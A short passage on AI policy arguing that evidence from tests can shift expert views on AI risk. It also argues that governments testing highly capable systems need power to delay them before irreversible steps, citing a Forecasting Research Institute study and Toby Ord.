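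New evidence may also change experts' minds when arguments can't. Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* discusses a Forecasting Research Institute study in which sceptics and worried experts debated for weeks. Their views hardly changed, but both sides expected the results of certain tests to change their estimates. *AI as Normal Technology* likewise argues that governments should make reducing uncertainty a major goal of AI policy.

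Information is most valuable before people take a step they can't reverse. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks building AI systems more capable than people would be almost impossible to reverse. A government that wants to test such systems first will also need the power to delay them if the results are bad.
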